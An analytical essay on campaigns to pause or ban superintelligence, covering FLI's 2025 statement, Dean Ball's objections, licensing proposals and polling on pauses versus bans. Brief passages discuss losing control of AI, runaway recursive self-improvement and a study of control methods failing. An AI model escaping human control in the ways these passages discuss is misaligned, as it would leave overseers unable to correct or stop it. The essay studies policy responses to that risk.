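The old threshold, GPT-4's level, had become hard to defend. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP. One was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had made publicly downloadable in July 2024 and had trained with almost twice GPT-4's estimated compute. Halting training above GPT-4's level in 2025 would have stopped work on replacements for everyday chatbots as well as frontier experiments. A compute limit at that level would also not have covered DeepSeek-R1.

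GPT-4 was still at the frontier when Aguirre published in November 2023, and MIRI announced its new strategy two months later. These dates don't support the explanation that campaigners first turned to superintelligence because GPT-4 had become ordinary. The outdated GPT-4 threshold better explains why nobody could simply reissue the 2023 letter in 2025, and probably why PauseAI removed GPT-4's name, but this is an inference from the timing.

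### What a narrower ban gains and what it misses

A ban on superintelligence would affect most people much less than a halt to frontier training would. Doctors, programmers and students could keep the AI they use. FLI made this point when it launched its statement in October 2025, and Hardin presented the demand as a call for controllable tools "rather than slowing down AI development". PauseAI also stressed that it wanted to ban only the largest general models.

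Aguirre also hoped to win over more powerful people. He found it baffling that venture capitalists would allow superintelligence, since it would destroy the start-ups they had invested in. He told governments that if humanity lost control of AI, the Chinese Communist Party and the US government would lose control of their countries, so each could want a ban for selfish reasons. He noted that armies probably could breed cloned soldiers but have chosen not to, though no one stopped them.

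One problem is that a company could obey the ban until just before it mattered. Yudkowsky thought that the important thresholds might not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one without noticing. Aguirre's own argument supports this concern, because if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, a law that permits AGI leaves very little time to enforce the ban on superintelligence.

By his numbers, the margin could be small. He wrote that many expert-level systems running in parallel at high speed would probably amount to a superintelligence. But if each expert-level system needed the same computing speed as GPT-4, his 2025 speed cap would allow 10,000 of them to work together at human pace. The training cap would also weaken over time. Aguirre cites research that found the compute needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five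 years a run of 10²⁷ FLOP could achieve what would have taken almost 10²⁹ at the start.

Campaigners can close these gaps by restricting AGI as well, by lowering the caps every year, or by stopping frontier development altogether, as MIRI wanted. Each would cover more of the AI that people already use, and so lose some of the support that the narrower demand was meant to attract. Aguirre accepted part of that loss by adding liability and licensing below the cap. A short public statement that names only superintelligence lets campaigners put off the choice until someone has to write the law.

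## The October 2025 statement: a ban with two conditions for lifting it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. In a single sentence, FLI called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which was not to be lifted before scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. In a short paragraph above the demand, FLI defined superintelligence, wrote that many leading companies aimed to build it in the coming decade, and listed concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to human extinction.

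The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By the end of October almost 65,000 people had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. In the summer of 2026 the institute's site for the statement showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, but its list of open letters showed 134,015 for the same statement.

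### What the sentence requires

The ban covers only AI that clearly beats every human at nearly every mental task. A model that surpasses every mathematician but can't remember last week's conversation might not count, and the word "essentially" in FLI's definition leaves open how many such weaknesses a superintelligence could have.

The statement's ban on development goes further than the licence FLI asked for in September 2023, which would have controlled only a model's release. But a company can't be sure in advance what a training run will produce, so a ban on development needs a rule for which projects it covers, and FLI didn't give one. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had declined to sign the 2023 letter but signed this statement, suggested that nobody should take an action with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. His rule would stop a company from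 escaping the ban by saying it was only trying to build a better assistant, but someone would still have to estimate that chance.

The words "not lifted before" make the two conditions necessary but not sufficient for lifting the ban. A legislature may keep the ban even if both are met. Hardin's press release uses "until" instead, which suggests that the ban would end once scientists and the public agreed.

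Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, not just that it can be. A careless company might ignore a reliable method, so they would need confidence in people and institutions as well as in the technology. "Controllably" adds a separate requirement. A benevolent superintelligence that nobody could switch off might be safe, but it would not be controllable.

FLI asked for scientific consensus rather than proof, although some people read the statement as asking for proof. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reported a call for a pause until the technology is "proven safe and controllable". Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (2025) described a ban until it is "reliably safe and controllable". Consensus is the easier standard to meet, because scientists can reach it on evidence that falls well short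 of proof, as they have for most vaccines.

| Part | March 2023 letter | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| Parties | All AI laboratories, with "all key actors" in the pause | Not stated |
| Start | Immediately | Not stated |
| End | After at least six months | Not before scientific consensus and strong public buy-in |
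| Enforcement | Laboratories stop voluntarily and verifiably; governments step in if they don't | Not stated |

In 2023 FLI specified who should stop and when, but barely said what would make it safe to resume. In 2025 it set conditions for lifting the ban, but barely said who should stop or when. Campaigners can also keep making the newer demand until somebody builds a superintelligence, whereas the demand for a pause failed on a particular day.

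The omissions would matter most to a government that wanted to act. FLI didn't say whether the ban would apply to armed forces, how inspectors would detect a violation, or what other countries should do if one refused to join. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor of innovation who signed the statement, described it in Asia Times as a call for a "global ban". A ban in one country would make little sense, but the word "global" isn't in the text.

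### Why FLI didn't ask for another pause

Neither Max Tegmark nor Anthony Aguirre seems to have explained publicly why FLI asked for a prohibition in 2025 rather than a second pause. They did explain why they opposed superintelligence, why they had left out the details and why the public should have a say, and the reason for the change has to be inferred from these remarks.

Tegmark came closest to explaining why FLI dropped the pause. In a debate held soon after the launch, transcribed in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he complained that many people in Congress thought the only choice was between more AI and less, or between going forward and stopping. He instead saw two paths, in which companies could build controllable tools as fast as they liked but wait 20 years for superintelligence if doing it safely took that long. A pause on all training above some level reflects the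 thinking he rejected. That may be part of why FLI dropped it, but he didn't say so.

He was more direct about the lack of detail, which he called a feature and not a bug. FLI wanted to show that most people oppose an uncontrolled race, and so create the political will for experts to write a law. FLI's introductory paragraph gives a similar purpose, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that others know it, which makes people less afraid to speak. Although the 2023 letter made a very different demand, Tegmark had described its purpose in much the same way, as a means of letting people admit their fears.

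The condition about public buy-in came from an objection to who was making the decision. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), Tegmark said that creating a smarter species should not be up to "unelected tech nerds in San Francisco". The 2023 letter had made a similar point more politely. Tegmark's precedent was human cloning, which could have been very profitable. In his account, scientists and the public discussed it in the 1970s and found it disgusting, and it became stigmatised and eventually illegal. FLI now wanted the agreement of the same two groups before anyone lifted a ban on superintelligence.

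Some signatories did compare the two demands. Williams wrote that this was "not a call for a temporary pause, as we saw in 2023", and welcomed a debate about where AI developers were heading. But a couple who fund AI research wrote in Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* that they had refused to support earlier pause appeals because they hoped laboratories and society would prepare in time. They signed the 2025 statement after seeing capabilities far outpace any preparation. They still described it as a pause, so for them only the timing of the demand had changed, not its form.

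The conditions also let people with different hopes sign the same statement, since the ban might end or might become permanent. In Hardin's release, Bengio talked about what researchers must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which treats the ban as a stage on the way there. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore thought it completely unnecessary.

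FLI appears to have recruited prominent signatories before the launch. A commenter on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a forum post by Ishual and others about a rival statement, had been circulating FLI's text "secretly" and thought FLI had secured some major signatories first. FLI's list of open letters dates the statement to 22 September 2025, a month before its release, which fits that account. Each extra detail in the statement would have given some of these people a reason not to sign.

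### Ball's objection

The most substantial criticism came from Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser. In Mowshowitz's account, Ball thought the statement was pleasant to sign only because it left out how a ban would be enforced. Ball argued that somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless countries coordinated, and that coordinating would require a global body with essentially unchecked power, which he considered very dangerous in itself.

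His other argument, made in the debate with Tegmark, was that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe by speculating. Researchers have to build at least large parts of it and test them under constraints. The ban forbids this, so it would block the evidence needed to lift it unless a government exempted an approved group of researchers. That group would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

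Ball surprised his opponents by saying that he would have stayed silent if FLI had written "we shouldn't do this ever". The phrase "until proven safe" worried him. A permanent ban would block more research than a conditional one, but it can be a moral position that requires only an ordinary law. A conditional ban also requires somebody to run the permitted research and somebody to judge the results. If Ball mainly feared the institution that would do this, his preference makes sense.

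Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had imagined that FLI added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. "I guess they were wrong," he wrote. Mowshowitz also thought most readers would see the conditions as a compromise, and he doubted that Ball would have kept quiet about a permanent ban. Kokotajlo was guessing at the drafters' motives, so his comment is not evidence of why FLI included the conditions, although it is consistent with the range of people who signed.

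Scott Alexander defended issuing statements of principle before detailed plans, arguing that people first establish that they care about something and then work out what to do. Ball conceded that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. Alexander also asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing, and Mowshowitz raised the same point. Mowshowitz thought Ball and Sriram Krishnan, a White House official who had endorsed Ball's criticism, offered no option between a global authority and building superintelligence at the first opportunity.

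Tegmark's example was child labour, which campaigners rightly wanted banned before anyone had settled the legal definition of "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are much easier to implement. He has a point, because an inspector can see children working in a factory, but inspectors have no experience of identifying a superintelligence. Mowshowitz doubted that this was relevant, and he was right if the aim is only to defend a vague slogan. Tegmark's comparison shows that people can reasonably demand a ban before they know how to write it, but not that anyone will manage to write a ban on superintelligence.

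### From a ban to a licence

When Ball pressed him in the debate to define superintelligence for a statute, Tegmark said the law needn't mention it. He would list the outcomes society won't accept, such as a system that overthrows the government or teaches terrorists to make biological weapons. A company would have to convince independent experts that its model wouldn't cause them. He compared this to the rules for nuclear reactors, under which, he said, a company must show before it starts building that a meltdown is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years.

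Tegmark would also sort AI into classes, as governments do with drugs, with very light requirements for a translation program and severe ones for the most powerful systems. He expected most of the industry to flourish and only the race to superintelligence to slow noticeably, because nobody could yet make the safety case for it.

Ball remarked that this was a licensing regime, not a ban, and Tegmark agreed that he had modelled it on how governments treat other technologies. He had recommended the same kind of regulator in September 2023, so the law he had in mind had changed much less in two years than FLI's public demand had. His proposal also omits the second condition. Experts at a drug regulator don't ask whether the public wants a new medicine, and a superintelligence that passed Tegmark's tests would likewise be legal however many people objected.

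Ball also objected to licensing. He thought that regulators lock in the assumptions of their time, and that American drug rules, which rely on average results in large groups, were badly suited to treatments designed for one patient. He feared that a regulator for something as general as AI would soon have to protect jobs as well as lives. He said he wouldn't worry much if the Supreme Court simply voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but a panel of unions and other interested parties might reject a harmless and useful model because it would put people out of work.

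This last fear applies even more to FLI's statement than to Tegmark's licence. Voters can refuse their buy-in for any reason, and Tegmark acknowledged that the signatories' reasons varied. Retired Admiral Mike Mullen was concerned about national security, others didn't want workers to depend on handouts, and religious leaders cared about human dignity. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the public's veto should cover only the risk of extinction or also a change in how everyone lives.

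Licensing does not solve Ball's problem with research either. Drug companies learn about side effects by first giving a medicine to a small number of people. Tegmark argued in the same debate that even one mistake with superintelligence could be too many, which rules out a small first trial. The evidence would have to come from weaker systems and from theory. As an example of such work, Tegmark said he and three students had calculated how often a popular method of controlling superintelligence would fail. In their most optimistic scenario, it failed 92% of the time. Researchers can evidently learn something without building superintelligence, but it is much harder to see how they could learn enough to approve it, since a method that works on weaker models may not work on a stronger one.

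The host, Liron Shapira, thought the whole disagreement resulted from how likely each man considered catastrophe. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments did nothing. Ball said 0.01%, but later said he had made that number up on the spot because he didn't take the question seriously. Shapira may be overstating the importance of these estimates, because Ball would distrust regulators even if his estimate were higher. But someone who shared Tegmark's estimate would be much more willing to accept a clumsy or even dangerous regulator.

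### Would the ban be slowing AI by now?

Mowshowitz argued in October 2025 that the statement's loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so any reasonable version of the ban would leave AI development more or less alone during that time. This is a sound reply to those critics, because people who think something can't happen soon lose little if a government forbids it soon. But the ban would have so little effect only if the critics are right about the timing.

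In the debate, Ball imagined a system that had largely solved mathematics, sped up many sciences, beat everyone at coding and legal reasoning, and accelerated AI research. He expected it by roughly 2030 and didn't think it would be dangerous in the way Tegmark feared. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he called some form of superintelligence very likely within 20 years.

Much of that system has arrived early. By December 2026, AI has settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, but it still doesn't outperform all humans at essentially everything. A ban on only finished superintelligence would not have outlawed any model now on sale, so Mowshowitz has been right so far on the narrowest reading.

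Mowshowitz's claim that the ban would have little effect for several years looks much weaker on his own reading of it, which forbids actions with a substantial chance of causing superintelligence. Companies are using AI to design better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. FLI believes this could run out of control, and in June 2026 it warned of "a runaway to superintelligence". That September, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called on FLI's behalf for immediate limits on the practice. If FLI is right about the danger, the ban would already apply to some of the most important work at the leading laboratories, just over a year after Mowshowitz made his prediction.

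People inside the laboratories are also taking a possible slowdown seriously. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these employees, some of them senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

How much the ban would slow development depends on how the official applying it estimates the risk. Suppose the law forbids any project with more than a 1% chance of leading to superintelligence. An official who puts the chance for the next frontier model at 0.1% would let every company continue, while one who puts it at 5% would stop them all, and both would be following the law. Ball had predicted that in practice a ban would mean picking a future model, say GPT-7, and declaring it too frightening. Models numbered GPT-6 are already on sale, so GPT-7 would now be the next generation.

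One signatory who commented on Mowshowitz's post thought FLI should have asked for a ban on AGI as well because they, like Aguirre, expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence. Another reader wanted the same but doubted that enough people would agree to it. If the signatory was right, an effective ban on superintelligence would have to start slowing the industry well before anyone came close to building it, and Mowshowitz's few quiet years would disappear on almost any timetable.

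### Could anyone ever lift it?

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met FLI's two conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever. People usually come to accept a technology by using it, but nobody can try superintelligence before deciding whether to allow it. However, few inventors of past technologies said their work might kill everyone, so a stricter test for superintelligence isn't obviously unfair.

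There is no obvious choice of who should judge whether the scientific condition has been met. Tegmark wants independent experts with no money at stake, but many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Excluding them would lose much of the relevant knowledge, while including them would give votes to people who might become rich if the ban ended. "Broad" consensus allows some dissent, but if 80 of 100 experts were satisfied and the other 20 expected human extinction, many people would not call that a consensus. The 80 might never persuade the rest without experiments that the ban prevents.

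Mowshowitz didn't believe anybody could prove a superintelligence safe. He thought developers could only reduce the risk to a level worth accepting, given what people would lose by going without it. Which level is acceptable isn't a scientific question, so scientists could agree completely on the size of the risk without settling whether to take it. This is a good argument for a second condition.

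A superintelligence built in one country could affect people everywhere, but FLI didn't say whether public buy-in means agreement in every country. Suppose ten countries have the ban and each independently has an 80% chance of wanting to end it. If all ten must agree, the chance of lifting it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If any one country can go ahead alone, the same level of public support makes it almost certain that at least one will.

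The public could also agree too early. Kokotajlo remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company needed "to sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and not let it be built. A company with a large advertising budget might win strong public support years before anyone knew how to control its product. Requiring scientific consensus as well protects against this. The public, in turn, can refuse consent if scientists are too willing to take risks.

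*Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, by Ishual and others, sets no conditions for lifting a ban. It argues that any ban can already be ended if scientists change their minds, the public follows, and somebody persuades the legislature. It acknowledges that a ban might outlast the danger, and gives nuclear power as an example of such delay. FLI's conditions describe almost the same process. Unless a treaty gave them legal force, a legislature could repeal the ban by an ordinary vote before either condition was met, or keep it long after both were met.

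FLI has since filled in some of what the statement omitted. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI lists among its projects, asks for independent overseers who could review highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them and prohibit those that might be uncontrollable. In *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Aguirre called for off-switches built into AI chips and said FLI believed that nobody should build highly superhuman AI, this time without mentioning any conditions. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he welcomed the leaders' call that September for better pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

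None of these texts sets out how to measure public buy-in. At the launch, Aguirre said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, and added, "We did – and they think it’s unacceptable." He meant a survey of 2,000 American adults. If such a poll is enough to show that the public refuses consent, a later one could presumably show that the public has given it, and the result would depend a good deal on how the question was worded.

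## What polls and message tests show about pausing and banning

FLI released a poll alongside its 2025 statement, so opinion research may have shaped the demand as well as helping to promote it. Campaigners may have learned that people preferred a ban on superintelligence to a pause, and changed their demand to match. They could have learned this from ordinary polls or from message tests, which are surveys, experiments or focus groups that measure how people respond to different wordings or arguments. This explanation holds only if someone had evidence before October 2025 that a ban was more popular than a pause, or at least not much less popular, and campaigners acted on it.

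### Support for a six-month pause in 2023

The polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about the letter's demand on 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the letter's date. It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". In total, 69% supported the pause (41% strongly and 28% moderately) and 13% opposed it.

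The original question gave one side of the argument, so YouGov tested whether that had influenced the answers. Between 7 and 11 April it surveyed 1,000 adult citizens, randomly giving each one of three wordings. Support for a six-month pause was 57% when the question didn't mention the letter (some accounts of the poll give 58%) and 61% with the original wording. It was 60% when the question added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that had enormous benefits. Opposition stayed between 19% and 22%.

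YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. But each version went to only about 333 people, which gives a margin of error of around five points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Between the two polls, support for a pause on the original question fell from 69% to 61%, more than chance would normally explain, even though the wording was the same. The second poll came later, left out non-citizens, and asked about several ways humanity might end before it asked about a pause, and any of these differences could explain the drop.

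Elsey and Moss (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, reported lower support in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. They surveyed 2,444 US adults on 14 April. Their question said that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed the letter and that other leaders disagreed. A pause was supported by 51% and opposed by 25%, while 20% were neutral. Among people who took a side, 67% were in favour, compared with 75% for YouGov's two-sided wording. The neutral option may therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

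Elsey and Moss warned that polls on such an unfamiliar subject may collect "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot when asked. In the same survey, 72% of respondents worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. These respondents may sincerely prefer a pause when a pollster mentions one, but they are unlikely to have a settled view on whether it should last six months.

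They also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70% said yes. One of the pollsters later commented under Clare's essay on the politics of pausing that "regulation" might be easier to advocate than a "pause", though perhaps not by much. So campaigners already had some published evidence in 2023 for asking for something milder than a pause. Tegmark asked for such an agency that September, but he gave safety and competition as his reasons.

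### Were bans already popular?

The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other minds, asked Americans about both a pause and a ban in its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It found that 69% supported a six-month pause on AI development, 63% supported banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems.

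The pause was six points more popular than the ban, which counts against the claim that polling favoured banning. But the gap is small, given that a ban is a much stronger demand. The institute drew the same lesson and wrote that AI safety advocates could expect to be "relatively successful with strong proposals". This is the best published evidence from the period that opinion research might have encouraged campaigners to demand more, but it seems to have come too late to start the change. The institute's summary uses forecasts from December 2023, and Aguirre had published his call to "close the gates" in November.

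The AIMS results also give reason to doubt such answers. When the institute asked people whether they supported regulation that slows AI development, 71% said they did, but when it asked whether they opposed it, 37% said they did. The two figures add up to 108%, so at least eight points must come from how the question was worded. Pollsters call this acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a question proposes.

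Respondents also supported many other bans. 72% supported a global ban on robot-human hybrids, compared with 63% for a ban on smarter-than-human AI. The institute didn't define these terms, and it acknowledged that support for such bans might reflect a general unease about advanced AI. The 63% figure therefore doesn't show that Americans had thought about superintelligence and decided to forbid it.

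AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) collected about 28 surveys and concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development "but not a ban on AI". That ban covers all AI, whereas the one in AIMS covers only smarter-than-human AI, which may explain why the findings seem to contradict each other. Only a ban on all AI would take away tools people already used, such as chatbots. A ban's scope may well affect its popularity more than the word "ban" does. That would support FLI's later decision to narrow its target, although FLI doesn't appear to have cited these surveys as a reason.

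AI Impacts also lists a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, in which 49% supported and 25% opposed a "legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". Support was eight points lower than for YouGov's plainest question about a six-month pause, perhaps because this pause was compulsory or had no stated length. AI Impacts cautions that AIPI favours restraint and that Rethink Priorities might have an agenda too.

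### FLI's poll of autumn 2025

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the poll that FLI released with its statement. The firm interviewed 2,000 US adults by text message and online panel from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. It gave them a definition of "superhuman AI" much like the one in FLI's statement and listed what such a system might do. It also told them that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that people disagree about whether anyone should build it. The answers therefore show what Americans think after a short lesson rather than what they thought beforehand.

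FLI reported that 64% did not want superhuman AI developed under present conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30% who thought it should never be developed and 34% who thought it should be developed only after confirmation that it would be safe and controllable. (Transformer discloses that FLI is a donor to its publisher.) Adding the two is fair if the question is whether companies should build superhuman AI now. But only the 34% hold a view close to FLI's demand, since the 30% want a permanent ban, and neither answer includes the public buy-in that FLI also calls for.

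People were more cautious about superhuman AI than about expert-level AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 57% opposed developing expert-level AI under present conditions, and 17% said it should never be developed. Opposition to superhuman AI was seven points higher, and nearly twice as many people wanted a permanent ban. This is some evidence that superintelligence was a good target for a campaign.

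In the same poll, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, the same share who opposed building superhuman AI. The match is partly luck, because respondents could support several approaches but had to pick one position on superhuman AI. Still, these results don't show that "ban" was a better word than "pause", or that a prohibition would attract people whom a pause would not.

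Regulation had more support than either a pause or a ban. "Slow, heavily regulated" development had 73% support, and Americans as a whole also preferred rules like those for pharmaceuticals or software to an immediate pause. The pause ranked second only among some groups, including people in households earning under $50,000 and people who had never used AI. If FLI had followed its own poll, it would have asked for a strict regulator, as it did in September 2023.

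### How 5% became 95%

In Hardin's press release, Tegmark summed up the poll as "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence", and Fortune (2025) repeated the line. He evidently got 95% by subtracting the 5% of respondents who wanted superhuman AI developed "as quickly as possible", which assumes that everyone else was against a race.

The poll doesn't support that. Bryson Gillette counted 16% of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI, meaning they wanted companies to develop it either as quickly as possible or through normal business processes. If 5% chose "as quickly as possible", about 11% chose normal business processes, which include competing to be first, and that is most of what people mean by the race. The firm classed another 16% as "ambiguous", and the remaining 4% or so presumably weren't sure. Around 31 of Tegmark's 95 percentage points are therefore Americans who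 had not said they opposed the development of superhuman AI.

FLI also described the 5% as the share who support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. But "normal business processes" could equally describe the status quo in 2025, in which case 16% supported it.

When respondents to the same poll were asked about several approaches one at a time, 39% of those who knew least about AI's abilities supported "unrestricted development". That group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone were almost 6% of all respondents (0.39 × 0.15 = 0.059). Among people who work in AI, support was 52%. Many of these supporters probably also supported regulation in their next answer, and the 5% figure reflects a question format that made them choose.

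The poll supports a weaker claim, that about two thirds of Americans didn't want superhuman AI built under present conditions and about one in six did. Opponents still outnumbered supporters by about four to one.

### Agreeing with a ban and choosing one

A pollster can ask people whether they agree with a proposal or make them choose between it and another. Agree/disagree questions measure whether people find a proposal acceptable by itself. Respondents don't have to give anything up to agree, so they can endorse two incompatible proposals, and acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, inflates support. Forced-choice questions measure which of two policies people prefer. They largely remove acquiescence, but the result depends on which alternative the pollster offers, and someone who strongly supports both policies is counted as supporting only one.

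The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since polled voters on a proposal very close to its 2025 demand. Its *AI Principles* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. The survey asked whether superintelligence should be "prohibited" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Of these voters, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure (the published figures add up to 102%). This principle got the least agreement of those FLI grouped under "Keeping Humans in Charge". A requirement that operators be able to shut powerful AI down promptly got 83%.

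AIPI got a higher figure when it put a similar idea in plainer words. It designed and ran the survey for its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) itself, polling 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Asked whether companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Question order may be one reason for the higher figure, because just before this item AIPI had asked voters to agree that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it.

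The two surveys differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but people seem more likely to agree with statements that use "smarter than humans" and "control" than with ones that use "superintelligence" and "prohibited". FLI probably did not choose the wording of its sentence only to maximise agreement.

AIPI then had the same voters choose between policies. The ban, as worded in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. Mandatory standards would require companies to build safeguards into their most advanced models, including safeguards to stop AI from evading human control. Under "no regulation", only AI users would be responsible for illegal activity.

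| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was standards. If the voters who preferred a ban to standards also preferred it to no regulation, the other 42 points, two thirds of the ban's support, came from people who would not choose it over standards. AIPI concluded that they were opposing unregulated AI more than they were calling for prohibition. It found the same pattern with local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards.

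Although 82% of voters agreed that smarter-than-human AI should wait, only 21% chose the ban, while 66% preferred standards. Since 82% and 66% add up to 148%, at least 48% of voters must have held both views. These views aren't necessarily contradictory. The ban covered everything more powerful than today's systems, much of which might be nowhere near smarter than humans. The standards were also meant to keep AI under human control, which is what the 82% wanted. A voter could reasonably expect the standards to stop dangerous systems without stopping all the others.

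AIPI's "ban" would last only until a condition is met and would cover any advance on current models. That makes it a conditional pause with nearly the scope of the March 2023 letter, and also different from the ban on superintelligence that FLI has asked for since 2025. Voters preferred mandatory standards to this pause by a wide margin, which is therefore bad news for PauseAI and MIRI in particular. AIPI didn't ask voters to choose between mandatory standards and a ban on superintelligence alone, which might have done better.

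What lawmakers are likely to offer determines which of the three pairings matters most. If Congress is choosing between a halt and doing nothing, campaigners can fairly cite the 63%. If a bill for compulsory safety standards has a real chance of passing, most of that support would probably shift to the bill.

A September 2026 poll found the highest support for a combined demand. Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal by Sanders and Casar to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Voters had to accept or reject the whole package, so the result can't show whether the pause, the ban or both attracted them.

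Asked alone, pauses and bans have had majority support in nearly every one of these polls, as the table shows.

| Date | Proposal, with no rival policy offered | Support |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Six-month pause, in four wordings, one of them asked twice | 51% to 69% |
| 2023 | Six-month pause, in the AIMS survey | 69% |
| 2023 | Ban on general AI smarter than humans, in the same survey | 63% |
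| Autumn 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
| February 2026 | Prohibition of superintelligence with FLI's conditions | 69% |
| June 2026 | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 82% |
| September 2026 | Temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% |

Apart from the 82%, support for pauses is almost indistinguishable from support for bans. Most sponsors found a majority for the policy they were promoting. FLI wanted to show opposition to superintelligence and found 64%, while AIPI, which has advocated "guardrails and oversight" since 2023, found that 66% preferred mandatory standards to a ban. Each organisation chose the alternatives its respondents saw, though that doesn't make either result false.

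### Jobs, children and extinction

Message tests have mostly compared reasons for restraining AI rather than the demands themselves. In the largest one here, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (published 10 November 2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations and want to mobilise the public to demand protection from AI. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, came last in every demographic group.

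Trippenbach and colleagues give three explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. A parent, for example, can imagine a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide, but not a machine taking apart the world. They say the line "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, may attract attention and then make people defensive.

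FLI's own poll seems to contradict this, because FLI wrote that extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power were the leading reasons people gave against advanced AI. But the results for each risk were close, with 61% to 66% of respondents calling it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Both results could also be right, because rating a risk as serious takes much less effort than writing to a senator about it. Most people may accept extinction as a reason, but few may act on it.

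If campaigners had followed the message test, they would have changed the reasons they gave more than their demand. Superintelligence is the kind of remote, unfamiliar danger that Trippenbach and colleagues advise against leading with. FLI's statement lists economic obsolescence before extinction among its concerns, which fits their advice, but the paper came out almost three weeks after the statement.

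In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests to find a message that would make catastrophic risks believable. In a dial test, people in a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which passages work. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious names no client.

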